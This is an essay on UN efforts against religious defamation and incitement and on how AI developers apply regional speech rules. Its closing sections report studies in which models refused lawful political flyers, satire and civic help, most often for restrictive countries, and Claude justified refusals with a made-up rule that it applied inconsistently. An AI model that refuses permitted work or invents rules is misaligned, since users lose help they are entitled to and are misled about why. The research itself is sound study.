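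The experts found two opposite failures, described in OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013). Authorities often failed to prosecute real incitement, while also using vague incitement laws to persecute minorities. The plan therefore proposes six factors for deciding whether a statement is serious enough to be a crime:

1. *Context.* A court should look at the social and political situation when the statement appeared. The same slur is more dangerous during riots than in a calm year.
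2. *Speaker.* What matters is the speaker's standing with the audience. A popular preacher can move people in a way that a stranger cannot.
3. *Intent.* The speaker must mean to incite the audience against the target group. Carelessness and recklessness are not enough, and neither is merely passing material on.
4. *Content and form.* This covers how provocative and direct the statement was, its style, and the kind of argument it made.
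5. *Extent.* A court should consider how public the statement was, how many people it reached, how often the speaker repeated it, and whether the audience could act on it.
6. *Likelihood, including imminence.* There must be a reasonable probability that the statement would lead fairly directly to action against the group. The action does not have to happen.

An OHCHR guide, ICLRS's *Threshold test* (2022), adds that a statement must meet all six parts to be a criminal offence. This makes the test stricter, but it is still imprecise because context and standing are matters of degree.

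The Danish cartoon of Muhammad with a bomb in his turban shows how the factors work. A national newspaper published it, so the speaker had standing and a large audience. But the drawing did not urge readers to do anything, people still dispute what the cartoonist meant, and it was unlikely to lead to an attack on Danish Muslims, so it very likely would not qualify as a crime under the test. The deadly protests of 2006 do not change this, because the sixth factor covers harm to the group that the speech targets, not violence by people it offends.

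The plan also distinguishes three kinds of speech: speech that is a crime, speech that may justify only a civil suit or an administrative penalty, and speech that deserves no legal penalty but still raises concerns about tolerance and civility. Much ridicule of religion falls into the third category. The experts recommended that states repeal their blasphemy laws, arguing that these laws are counterproductive because they suppress debate within and between religions.

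The Rabat test is a universal rule that can give different results in different places. In her introduction to the report, the High Commissioner wrote that courts must take account of local conditions, history and political tensions. A statement about an ethnic minority could be lawful in a peaceful country and criminal in one close to civil war, even if both countries applied the same standard correctly. (Some of the factors fit AI models badly. A private answer usually has an audience of one, and a court would probably have to look for intent in the user or the developer.)

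### Whether the OIC gave up the old concept

Blitt has collected the best evidence that it did not, at least in the first year. In June 2011, three months after the Council's vote, the OIC's foreign ministers called on all states to make defamation of Islam punishable by law and asked for a binding treaty. In another resolution, they told member states to keep voting for the defamation texts as a bloc while "exploring alternative approaches", including Resolution 16/18. In September, Pakistan told the Council again that the old resolutions remained valid, and Kuwait's delegate said that her country's law banned opinions that scorned or degraded any religion.

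Blitt also counts paragraphs in an OIC communiqué from that month. Ten dealt with defamation, Islamophobia and incitement, and seven with Libya, Afghanistan, Syria and Iraq combined. The count is weaker evidence than the resolutions because it groups defamation with discrimination against Muslims, which Resolution 16/18 also condemns.

Meanwhile, the OIC and the United States were working together to carry out the resolution. They hosted a ministerial meeting in Istanbul in July 2011, which led to a series of expert meetings called the Istanbul Process. The first, in Washington that December, discussed how to enforce laws against discrimination and how governments could work with religious minorities. İhsanoğlu sent a message saying that the OIC did not insist on any particular title or content, as long as the UN addressed its members' concerns. Blitt finds this hard to believe, given what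 the foreign ministers had just adopted.

Blitt expected the consensus to come under strain once officials had to define terms such as "incitement" and "hostility". A sign of this had already appeared in April 2011, when the UN committee drafting additions to the convention against racism dropped the topic of incitement because its members could not agree on the wording. He predicted that the Istanbul Process would end in vague standards, a public breakdown or endless committee work.

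The first prediction has proved the most accurate. Governments still have not agreed on a definition of incitement, despite later meetings in London, Geneva, Doha, Jeddah, Singapore and The Hague. Blitt was right that the OIC had not changed its mind in 2011, but he was too pessimistic about the UN, because the OIC never brought the defamation resolution back to a vote.

Sympathy for protecting beliefs also extended beyond the OIC. In September 2012, *Innocence of Muslims*, an American online video that insulted Muhammad, set off violent protests. As du Plessis recounts, UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon said that free expression cannot be protected when people use it "to provoke or humiliate some others' values and beliefs". The EU's foreign policy chief joined the heads of the OIC and the Arab League and an African Union commissioner in a statement on the importance of "respecting all prophets".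 Neither statement had legal force, but Ban's remark contradicted General Comment 34, adopted about a year earlier.

### From defamation to hate speech

In 2019 the UN launched a strategy on hate speech, which it defined as communication that attacks a person or group, or uses "pejorative or discriminatory language" about them, because of their religion or another part of their identity. In *Same Horse, Different Color*, Von Kessler (2022) argues that OIC states failed to establish defamation of religion as a legal concept and are now trying to fit it into this definition.

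The definition requires no intent, no call to action and no likelihood of harm, so much of what the Rabat experts wanted to leave unpunished would count as hate speech. But it still covers only speech about people. "Muslims are stupid" easily fits it, while "the Qur'an is badly written" does not, unless an official decides that insulting the book insults its readers. The strategy is a plan for the UN's own work and creates no new crime. The risk is that governments will use a definition meant for monitoring and education in criminal law.

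The wording of UN texts has shifted in the direction von Kessler describes. In Resolution 16/18, the Council deplored violence against people over their religion, and against their homes, businesses, schools and places of worship. The UN General Assembly's *Promoting interreligious and intercultural dialogue and tolerance in countering hate speech* (2025) repeats that sentence almost exactly but adds "religious symbols" and "holy books" to the list. Burning someone else's prayer book is already a crime in most countries, but the case is harder when a protester burns his own copy.

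### The Qur'an burnings of 2023

In June 2023 an Iraqi refugee burned pages of the Qur'an outside Stockholm's main mosque. On behalf of the OIC, Pakistan requested an urgent debate and proposed Resolution 53/1. Belgium asked for a vote on behalf of the Council's EU members, and the resolution passed on 12 July by 28 votes to 12, with 7 abstentions. Al-Monitor's *UN rights council condemns Koran burnings despite splits* (2023) reports that countries from Europe and the Americas thought a little more work could have produced a unanimous text.

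The 28 supporters were 70% of the states that voted yes or no, a larger share than any of the defamation resolutions had won in the Council. Argentina, which had turned against those resolutions by 2010, voted yes, as did India, South Africa and Ukraine. Chile and Mexico abstained. But the Council's membership had changed since 2010, and the new resolution called for less.

The UN Human Rights Council's *Countering religious hatred constituting incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence* (2023) is ambiguous about whether desecrating a holy book counts as religious hatred regardless of intent. In the preamble, the Council affirmed that the law must prohibit public burning of a holy book "with the intent to incite discrimination, hostility or violence". This roughly follows Article 20(2), although under the Rabat test, the likelihood of harm would also matter. In paragraph 1, however,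 the Council condemned the recent desecrations of the Qur'an as examples of religious hatred without mentioning intent. In *UN passes contested resolution condemning “desecration of sacred books and religious symbols”*, Humanists International objects that the resolution treats all such desecration as religious hatred, which is a fair reading of paragraph 1 but not of the preamble.

Both sides appealed to Resolution 16/18. According to Ultes's *Urgent debate on Quran burning and key votes* (2023), states that voted against the new resolution recalled the 2011 consensus and the high threshold in Article 20(2). The American ambassador, Michèle Taylor, said Resolution 16/18 had proved that the Council could condemn hatred of Muslims and still respect free expression. Pakistan's ambassador, Khalil Hashmi, said the new resolution was in line with it. UNOG Newsroom's *HRC 53* (2023) has the recording.

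Hashmi also challenged the distinction between protecting people and protecting beliefs. He called it misleading to say that human rights law protects individuals and not a religion or a sacred book, and compared the resolution to protecting people from the effects of climate change. He seems to mean that a law can protect people by regulating something else. That is true, but a heatwave harms people whatever they think of it. Burning a book harms people only by distressing those who revere it or by encouraging others to harm them. Article 20(2) already covers such encouragement, so the disagreement is about whether the law should also protect people from distress.

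Denmark, which had also seen Qur'an burnings, soon changed its law. On 7 December 2023 its parliament voted 94 to 77 to ban "inappropriate treatment" of a text with significant religious importance to a recognised religious community, as the Library of Congress' *Denmark* (2023) translates it. The ban covers burning, tearing or defiling such a text in public or in a video for wider distribution. The penalty is a fine or up to two years in prison, according to DW's *Denmark parliament adopts bill prohibiting Quran burnings*. Denmark had repealed its blasphemy law only six years earlier.

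The new law is narrower than a typical blasphemy law because it restricts how people treat a book, not what they say about it. Its wording would still allow *Jyllands-Posten* to publish its 2005 cartoons. But the law protects an object, does not require hatred or incitement, and covers only communities the state recognises. All three features are hard to reconcile with General Comment 34.

The government cited security as its reason. According to Religion News Service, the justice ministry said that "systematic mockery" had contributed to a greater threat of terrorism in Denmark. National security is a legitimate aim under the ICCPR, and a government that expects an attack has to take it seriously. But the threat came from people who might react violently to the burnings. Denmark had long opposed the defamation resolutions, yet it now restricted expression partly because of how offended people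 might respond. The OIC had made the same argument in 2009, and it was among its weakest.

In May 2025 a Danish court imposed the first fines, on two men. One had torn pages from an English edition of the Qur'an and dropped the book in a puddle, live on the Facebook page of an anti-Islamic party. The other, Rasmus Paludan, who founded the party, said he had appealed (Dawn's *Denmark fines two for desecrating Holy Quran* (2025)).

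### What governments still agree on

The consensus on Resolution 16/18 survived the split of 2023. In March 2026 the Council adopted the latest text in the series without a vote, as UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Concludes Sixty-First Regular Session after Adopting 38 Resolutions* records. The sponsors included Australia, Canada, Germany, Norway, Spain, and Pakistan on behalf of the OIC. Germany had argued with Pakistan over the first defamation text in 1999 and voted against Resolution 53/1. According to the campaign group Freedom of Conscience, the 2026 text repeats the eight actions, including the call to criminalise incitement to imminent violence, and creates no new legal standards.

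Fifteen years of agreement on the same wording is an achievement, and it matters that the wording refers to persons. When the OIC wanted to condemn the burning of the Qur'an, it had to argue that this was incitement against Muslims, whereas in the 2000s it had only needed to argue that the burning insulted Islam. Still, adoption without a vote shows only that no member of the Council wanted to force one. States with opposite views of blasphemy can all support the text because it never mentions blasphemy laws.

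Blasphemy laws remain in force in many countries. Blasphemy carries the death penalty in Pakistan, which proposed Resolution 16/18, and Sri Lanka's penal code prohibits some expressions that hurt religious feelings, according to Media Defence. In 2024 Secretary-General António Guterres reaffirmed that blasphemy laws are incompatible with human rights (Humanists UK, *Choose human rights, not blasphemy laws*, 2024), but the UN cannot make a government repeal them.

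Governments also haven't agreed on where incitement begins. Paragraph 5(f) refers to imminent violence, Article 20(2) adds discrimination and hostility, and the Rabat factors leave the decision to a court that knows the local situation. In a June 2025 resolution, the UN General Assembly acknowledged that hate speech has no universally agreed definition and called on technology companies to build safeguards into AI model training to counter harms including hate speech. A developer that follows this request will have to choose a definition itself.

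## Where a regional speech rule can be placed in an AI system

After choosing a speech rule for one country, a developer has to decide which part of its system will enforce the rule. It can train the rule into the model, or leave the model unchanged and filter requests and answers. This choice largely determines whether the rule also affects people in other countries.

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures, using the UN's six official languages. They found widespread refusals and omissions, mostly tailored to the developer's domestic audience. A test like this usually can't show which part of the system causes them.

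### Rules inside the model

A language model learns from an enormous collection of text, and the result is a file of *weights*, the numbers it uses to compute each word of an answer. The earliest place to apply a speech rule is the text. A developer could delete mockery of religion from it, and a government can shape it without any developer's help by controlling what people publish.

*Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) describes a study by Yang and Roberts of word embeddings, which are numerical records of which words tend to appear in similar contexts. Embeddings trained on Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia that Chinese readers use in place of the blocked Chinese Wikipedia, had weaker associations with democracy and freedom. An app built on these embeddings can inherit the slant even if its users are outside China. Hardly anybody will notice, because there is no written rule to find and the app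 never refuses a request. Removing the slant properly requires retraining on different text.

Training data is also an unreliable place for a rule. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) point out that developers can't realistically remove every objectionable passage from so much text, and that models sometimes make things up anyway. A model trained on satirical verse and, separately, on texts about the founder of a religion can produce satirical verse about that founder.

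Post-training, where developers teach a model how to respond and what to refuse, is more precise. The best-studied case is DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. *R1dacted* (2025) collected more than 10,000 prompts that R1 censors, many on subjects sensitive in China. The censorship persists across languages and passes to models derived from R1. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), this suggests that it comes from training and not only from a filter on DeepSeek's own service.

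A model receives the text of a request but not the user's network address, so a rule trained into its weights can react only to the request's subject or language unless the developer adds the user's country to the text. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity in Chinese cities such as Beijing, in American cities and in invented towns, changing only the place names and the name of the government. Models developed in China refused substantially more often when the request concerned China. If this behavior is in the weights, a student in Copenhagen who asks about Beijing gets the same refusal as somebody in Beijing.

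Users can see that a model has refused, but not why. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) notes that even researchers can't tell trained behaviour from an external filter in closed models. Open weights make this easier, but they also let outsiders undo the rule. Independent groups have altered R1's behaviour without retraining it from scratch. One method removes the parameters most associated with censorship and largely preserves the model's benchmark scores. Only the developer can do this to a closed model, and would have to test the changed model again before release.

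A developer can also tune a separate version for one country without changing the global model. OpenAI is piloting a version of ChatGPT with local curricula for students in Estonia, and Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reports on one for the government of the United Arab Emirates. According to Albergotti, OpenAI adapts the existing model through post-training because retraining the whole model would cost too much. The change reaches people abroad only if they use that version. It is also easier to detect than a rule in a single global model, since anyone with access to both versions can ask them the same questions and compare the answers. The developer can withdraw the national version without affecting the global one, but has to maintain and test every version it offers, so this approach suits a few large customers better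 than 190 countries.

### Why a trained rule travels and a filter does not

A speech rule trained into a model's weights is copied whenever the weights are. A filter is a separate program on one company's servers, so people who download the model don't get it. Liu and colleagues write that restrictions in the weights "accompany every downstream copy, fine-tune, and deployment". *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the result "censorship leakage", because people who use a product built on DeepSeek may not know which model it uses. The American coding tool Cursor, for instance, drew criticism in March 2026 for building its Composer 2 model on Kimi 2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

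A rule trained into a closed model has a similar effect on deployers. The weights never leave the company, but every business that builds on the model sends its requests to those same weights, so the rule applies in all of their products.

In distillation, a developer trains a new model on an older one's answers without copying its weights. *R1dacted* found that R1's censorship passed imperfectly to distilled models. In July 2026 the AI company CTGT reported that none had passed from DeepSeek V4 Flash to a model it had distilled. When asked about Uyghur detention camps, the DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of them, while the new one described "internment-type facilities", according to Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. CTGT compared answers to 152 pairs of prompts but tested only one pair of models, and didn't establish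 why the censorship disappeared. It had designed the new model for financial work, so the training answers may have contained little about politics. The result is encouraging for companies that distil Chinese models but has little bearing on those that run the original weights.

### Rules around the model

A developer can put a regional speech rule in the system prompt, which holds its standing instructions to the model. These are written in ordinary language, so a developer could tell the model not to satirise the founders of religions when the user is in Turkey. The developer can also change the instructions quickly, as xAI did with Grok's in July 2025. Users don't normally see them unless the developer publishes them. An instruction that isn't limited to a country affects everyone who uses that product, but it doesn't affect the products of deployers, who write their own system prompts.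 The main weakness is reliability, because a model may interpret the same instruction differently from one request to the next.

Filters do not rely on the model's cooperation. Ablove and colleagues studied them in five Chinese chatbots: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. In March 2025 they sent each service 80 sensitive questions in English and in both forms of written Chinese, five times over, and recorded the traffic between the browser and the company's servers. They found blocking at three stages:

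1. *The request.* The service rejects the question before the model starts to answer.
2. *The search.* Some services look up web pages and then stop, before or after the results arrive.
3. *The answer.* The model starts writing, and the service replaces or cuts off the text, sometimes after the user has seen part of it.

The services were very consistent in blocking requests but not in blocking answers. Of the 349 cases in which a service blocked an answer at least once, it did so in all five attempts in only 29, probably because a model words its answer differently each time and only some versions contain whatever triggers the filter. The filters also blocked plain facts. Qwen correctly answered "Who is the leader of China?" and then replaced the answer with a content warning.

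A company can switch off a filter without retraining anything, which matters if a court later overturns the order behind it. But users may have trouble telling that a filter exists. When DeepSeek blocked a question, the block looked like an ordinary refusal on screen, and the researchers needed traffic records to tell the difference. A developer could avoid this confusion by showing a notice. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) promises that ChatGPT will mark anything it omits for legal reasons, naming the type of information and the reason for removing it. This promise covers products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, so a deployer's customers may never see a notice. The same document allows localisation to affect language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts.

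The remaining option is to apply restrictions according to the country of the user's account or network address. A location check only determines who gets the filter, the instruction or the national version, so the developer can use it to avoid applying a rule to users abroad. The check is as easy to remove as a filter. People outside the country can see what is missing by comparing their answers with those given to somebody inside. But the rule will be misapplied if the developer has the wrong location for a user.

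### Finding out which country's law applies

A Paris court examined this problem in 2000. Yahoo's American auction site listed Nazi objects, whose display is an offence in France, and a French anti-racism group and a French Jewish student group sued. In May the judge ordered Yahoo to make access to the auctions impossible. Yahoo answered that no technology could do this, so the court appointed three experts, including Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's designers.

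The County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000) includes the experts' findings. They estimated that Yahoo could recognise about 70% of French users from their IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on a network. Many of the rest used international providers such as AOL, whose customers in France appeared to be in Virginia. Two of the experts thought that asking these users to declare their nationality would raise the success rate to nearly 90%. Cerf objected that people could lie, that many would consider the question an invasion of privacy, and that users all over the world would have to answer it because of one French order. The judge noted that Yahoo already showed French-language advertisements to visitors from France. He gave the company three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs for each day of delay.

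The experts wanted Yahoo to block both people in France and French citizens elsewhere, and the judge treated a declaration of nationality as a statement of location, although the two can differ. A Danish tourist in Istanbul is subject to Turkish law for a week, while a Turkish emigrant in Berlin lives under German law for years. An IP address identifies the correct country for both, at least if the provider is local. The country registered on their accounts is wrong for both, unless the emigrant has updated hers.

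The emigrant may still have reason to worry about Turkish law. The German foreign ministry has warned that statements made legally in Germany can lead to penalties in Turkey, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *German Foreign Ministry issues travel alert on Turkey*. But that risk comes mainly from what people say publicly, and she can judge it for herself. A developer that withheld answers from every Turkish citizen abroad would be enforcing Turkish law outside Turkey, and would need to know its users' nationality.

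Deployers add more uncertainty. A company in Singapore can build an app on an American model and sell it to people in Turkey. The model's developer receives each request from the app company's server, so it knows the reader's location only if the company shares it. All three countries' laws could apply to a single answer, but the developer may not know that Turkey is involved.

Every request contains language, which makes it a convenient substitute for the user's location, but an unreliable one. In *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the US government's AI testing centre at NIST found that the Chinese model's answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when the questions were in Chinese, but 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Whether or not Moonshot, the model's developer, intended this, it is a bad way to apply Chinese law, because a student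 in Taipei who writes in Chinese gets the more restricted answers, while a student in Shanghai who writes in English mostly avoids them.

The effect doesn't always favour English. Qwen's filter blocked two of three English questions about disputed sovereignty, though the service usually answered those two in Chinese. Language is also an unreliable guide to a user's location, since Turkish is widely spoken in Germany and Cyprus, and English is spoken so widely that it is almost no guide at all.

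Courts treat language as evidence of whom a published statement is aimed at. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court accepted a case against xAI over a Grok post because the post was in German, addressed German users and concerned a German association, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*. Using language this way is sensible for an existing post that offers other clues as well, but a developer that has to decide before answering a private question often has only the language as evidence.

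### One poem, four requests

Suppose a developer has decided to withhold satirical poems about the founders of religions from users in Turkey. (A private answer would probably break neither Turkey's blasphemy law nor the similar German one, since both concern public insults, but a cautious developer might withhold it anyway.) Four people ask for such a poem:

- A user in Ankara asks the developer's chatbot in Turkish.
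- A Turkish citizen in Berlin also writes in Turkish, from an account she opened before she emigrated.
- A student in Copenhagen writes in English. Denmark's 2023 law on holy books doesn't cover poems.
- A reader in Izmir asks in Turkish through a Turkish newspaper's app. The newspaper has a Turkish business account with the developer but rents a server in Frankfurt.

In the table, "yes" means the person gets the poem. The chatbot gives the national version to anyone currently in Turkey, and the last two restrictions also cover deployers.

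| Where the developer puts the rule | Ankara | Berlin | Copenhagen | Newspaper app |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Post-training of the global model | No | No | No | No |
| National version for Turkey | No | Yes | Yes | Only if the newspaper uses the global version |
| Instructions or filter on the chatbot, for everyone | No | No | No | Yes |
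| Filter on the chatbot, for requests in Turkish | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Restriction by account country | No | No | Yes | No |
| Restriction by network address | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Restricting by network address gives the intended result for all three chatbot users. It fails for the newspaper because the developer sees a request from Frankfurt, while the poem reaches a reader in Izmir. Restricting by account country blocks that poem, but it also restricts what the newspaper's readers in Germany and the emigrant in Berlin can see.

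The newspaper is better placed than the developer to apply the rule in the app, because it knows more about its readers and is already responsible under Turkish law for what it publishes. A developer could leave the decision to the newspaper or require it to pass on each reader's country. Neither is possible if the refusal is in the global model's weights, in which case the model also refuses to give the poem to the student in Copenhagen.

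### How far courts have extended their orders

The judge in the Yahoo case claimed jurisdiction because displaying the objects in France broke French law and caused harm there. When Yahoo argued that a ban would affect users throughout the world, he answered that it could filter out French users. He required a restriction only in France but encouraged a worldwide one, noting that Yahoo already banned human organs, drugs, cigarettes and live animals from its auctions and that adding Nazi symbols would cost it very little.

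Nineteen years later, the European Union's highest court, the CJEU, ruled on the same question for search engines. In some circumstances, people in the EU can have Google remove links from search results for their name. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, demanded that Google remove such links from every version of its search engine. Google offered geo-restriction, hiding the links from searches made in the person's home country. The CNIL found this insufficient and fined Google 100,000 euros.

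In *Google v CNIL*, on 24 September 2019, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law does not require search engines to remove links worldwide. The court noted that many countries don't recognise a right to have links removed, and that the balance between privacy and access to information varies around the world. Google still had to remove the links for searches throughout the EU, and to prevent or at least "seriously discourage" users there from reaching them. The court added that EU law doesn't prohibit worldwide removal either, so a national court or authority could still order it after weighing the rights involved.

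*Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* followed nine days later. A Facebook user had insulted Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian Green politician, in a comment that Austrian courts found unlawful. Taylor Wessing (2019) reports that Facebook had disabled the post only in Austria. According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment in Case C-18/18* (2019), EU law allows a national court to order removal worldwide, as long as the court takes international law into account. The order may also cover identical comments and, within limits, equivalent ones.

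According to Reed Smith's *Monitoring online content* (2019), critics of the Facebook ruling accused the court of letting the EU countries most inclined to censorship set speech standards for the world, and of contradicting *Google v CNIL*. The first criticism is a reasonable worry. The second is mostly wrong, because the court held in the Google case that EU law does not require worldwide removal, and in the Facebook case that EU law does not forbid it. A developer's regional filter may therefore satisfy one European court and not another.

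Determined users can get around all of these designs, and NIST (2026) notes that people who run open-weight models themselves can circumvent the safeguards. But a restriction that stops most people may still be enough for a court, because the court in *Google v CNIL* accepted an imperfect barrier.

### Where the comparison with web pages breaks down

The rulings on Google and Facebook concerned text that already existed. A judge could read the Austrian comment, declare it unlawful and order Facebook to hide it, and everybody would know what the order covered. A model writes the satirical poem only when somebody asks for it, and the next person to ask will get a different one. An order would therefore have to describe a kind of poem, and the developer would have to decide whether each new poem fits. Liu and colleagues similarly write that restrictions on models attach to requests rather than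 items.

The Facebook ruling shows how big this difference is. It allows orders against equivalent comments only if the messages remain "essentially unchanged" and the platform does not have to make an independent assessment. An order against insulting poems about a prophet would meet neither condition. But the ruling protects companies that host other people's words, and AI developers may not qualify. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that in May 2026 the court held Google directly responsible for false claims in its AI-generated search summaries.

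Specific factual claims are easier to handle than satire. The Hamburg court barred xAI from repeating Grok's false statement that Campact, a German campaign group, received a large share of its money from federal funds. Because the order covers a specific statement, xAI can test compliance by asking Grok how Campact is funded. When Heise did this after the injunction, Grok answered correctly that taxes do not fund Campact (*LG Hamburg*). One correct answer doesn't prove that Grok will never repeat the claim, but it is clear what would count as a violation.

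Geo-restriction can also work for a well-defined function. In January 2026, after a scandal over sexualised images, X said it would "geoblock" Grok's ability to generate images of real people in bikinis or underwear wherever that is illegal, DW reported. It also stopped the Grok account from editing photographs of real people in this way for all users worldwide. A filter can recognise a bikini fairly well, but deciding whether a poem mocks a prophet, criticises his followers or imitates an old devotional style takes much more judgement. A developer that wants to avoid trouble will probably block all three kinds of poem.

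## How one country's speech restrictions reach users in other countries

A country's speech restrictions can affect people abroad even without a court order or a developer's regional rule. In March 2026, testers using an Australian internet address asked ten AI models for flyers and poems attacking various governments. The models refused more than twice as often when the government punishes such criticism. Australian law allows people to mock both the king of Thailand and King Charles III, but the models were less likely to help mock the Thai king.

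Spillover is the effect of one country's speech restriction on users elsewhere. Several research teams published evidence of it in 2026. They mostly agree on what models do but are much less sure why.

### Refusals to criticise governments

The broadest test is the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), which covered ten models, including Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The Board is a panel of 20 experts that makes binding decisions about what Meta must allow on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta funds the Board through a trust that Meta does not control, and the Board says Meta had no role in the research. Llama showed one of the larger gaps, so there is no sign that the funding softened the results.

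The testers compared five restrictive jurisdictions (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five permissive ones (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In each they chose four targets: a high office, a named leader, a governing institution or ruling party, and the government in general. They made seven requests about every target:

- *Critical material:* a flyer for a protest, and a satirical limerick.
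- *Opinions:* yes-or-no answers on whether the target had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it, and whether the user should support it.
- *Violence:* an argument justifying violence against the target, and a limerick depicting or endorsing violence.

The researchers sent each request five times to models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Technical failures reduced the planned 14,000 responses to 13,524. All requests were in English and went through the cloud services that deployers use, with the optional content filters turned off. The results therefore describe the models that other companies build on, and the ChatGPT and Gemini apps may respond differently.

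The testers counted evasions, such as a flyer that praised the king or stayed neutral about him, as refusals to write a critical flyer. An automated classifier sorted most of the responses and agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a separate sample.

| Type of request | Refusals, permissive jurisdictions | Refusals, restrictive jurisdictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flyers and limericks | 14% | 34% |
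| Opinions | 41% | 41% |
| Violent material | 94% | 92% |

The Oversight Board estimates that the odds of refusing critical material were 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions, after adjusting for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets. The confidence interval is wide, from 2.75 to 27.1, probably because there were only ten jurisdictions, but even the lower end would be a large effect.

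In the other two rows, models gave opinions about Saudi Arabia as readily as about Chile on average, so they weren't simply avoiding sensitive countries. The gap appeared when users wanted material to distribute.

The Oversight Board describes the result as restrictive governments limiting speech in free countries, and gives the example of protesters in Brisbane who want material about events in China. The flyer request, however, described a protest in the country concerned and didn't mention Australia. A flyer against the Thai king was therefore presumably for use in Thailand, where somebody could be imprisoned for it.

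The limerick is a better test of spillover than the flyer because it implies nothing about where the user is. Models generally refused limericks less often than flyers, so the headline figures, which combine the two, probably overstate how often a model refuses to write something that the user could safely publish at home.

Refusal rates also varied widely between models. Grok 4 Fast never refused a request for a flyer or a limerick. Llama 4 Maverick refused no requests about permissive jurisdictions and 30% of those about restrictive ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the Board calls Claude Sonnet 4, refused 16% and 59%, respectively.

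For the Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI models, the percentages in the main text differ from those in a table about Taiwan. For example, the text reports that Gemini 3 Flash refused no critical material, but the table shows it refusing a quarter of the requests about Taiwan. The table's row labels are probably in the wrong order, because its values match the percentages in the text if the models are listed alphabetically. The appendix has no rates for individual models that could confirm this. The overall 14% and 34% are unaffected and are the safest figures to rely on, though they describe the models of early 2026, which developers have since replaced with newer ones.

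### Rules that the models made up

Many refusals came with an explanation. When Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write a flyer against President Erdoğan, it cited a rule against targeting world leaders that "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. It refused all five against each of Xi Jinping, Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman and King Vajiralongkorn of Thailand, and four out of five against each of Erdoğan and Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te.

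As far as the Oversight Board could tell, no such rule existed. A model generates explanations of its own behaviour just as it generates other text, so they can be fluent and wrong. An invented rule is worse for the user than a refusal with no explanation, because a user who believes the rule will think it applies to every leader alike and will have no reason to test the model with another leader's name.

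Gemini 3 Pro almost always mentioned lèse-majesté or criminal penalties when a request concerned the king of Thailand or Cambodia. DeepSeek-V3 warned that a flyer against the Saudi government could violate Saudi law. These explanations may be no more reliable than Claude's, but they fit the overall pattern of refusals.

Refusal rates don't follow the law very closely, however. Turkey enforces its law against insulting the president, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer they were asked for against Erdoğan. Taiwan strongly protects free speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate for critical material, above at least one of the restrictive jurisdictions. Taiwan stood out most in Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 47.5% for the other four permissive jurisdictions. For Claude Sonnet 4, the corresponding rates were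 47.5% and 7.5%.

Taiwanese law can't explain this. The models may treat Taiwan as a sensitive subject because of its dispute with China, although the Board did not test this explanation. If so, their responses depend more on a place's reputation for political trouble than on its laws.

### Changing only the name of the country

A flyer against Xi Jinping and one against the president of Chile differ in many ways besides the law, since the two men have different records and far more people have written about Xi. The experiment by Liu and colleagues avoids most of these differences because it changed only the places and the government named in each request. The foreign cities were in countries such as France, Canada and Japan. The 216 political requests covered 18 policy topics, including pensions, the minimum wage and voter identification.

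| Models | Refusals, Chinese cities | Refusals, foreign cities | Refusals, invented towns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four developed in China | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four developed in the US | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models, one from each country | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The Chinese model Kimi K2.6, for example, gave a detailed plan for a lawful petition in a Canadian city but declined to help with the same petition in Chinese cities, pointing to officially approved channels instead. The models treated invented towns much like Toronto or Lyon, so unfamiliar place names did not cause the refusals.

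But every real foreign city in the experiment was in a democracy, so the design can't distinguish a model that protects the Chinese government from one that refuses wherever political activity is dangerous. Some of the effect is probably general caution, because American models also refused more often when the setting was China, and their developers have no obvious reason to protect the Chinese government. The gap was 62 percentage points for the Chinese models and 23 for the American ones, which suggests that caution doesn't fully explain the Chinese models' refusals. Adding Saudi or Turkish cities would show how much it does explain.

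The researchers also wrote the requests as if from an "ordinary citizen" who wanted to recruit fellow residents or write about local life. As with the Board's flyers, the user appeared to be in the restrictive country, wherever the researchers actually were.

Comparing Chinese and American models as groups is less reliable than changing the country within one request. Liu and colleagues also tested whether Chinese models are especially likely to refuse harmful political requests, such as help with rigging an election, compared with other harmful requests. The two groups differed by 18 percentage points on this measure, but when the researchers reassigned the eight models to the two groups in every possible way, about a quarter of the groupings produced a difference at least as large. The original difference disappeared when they left out two permissive American models.

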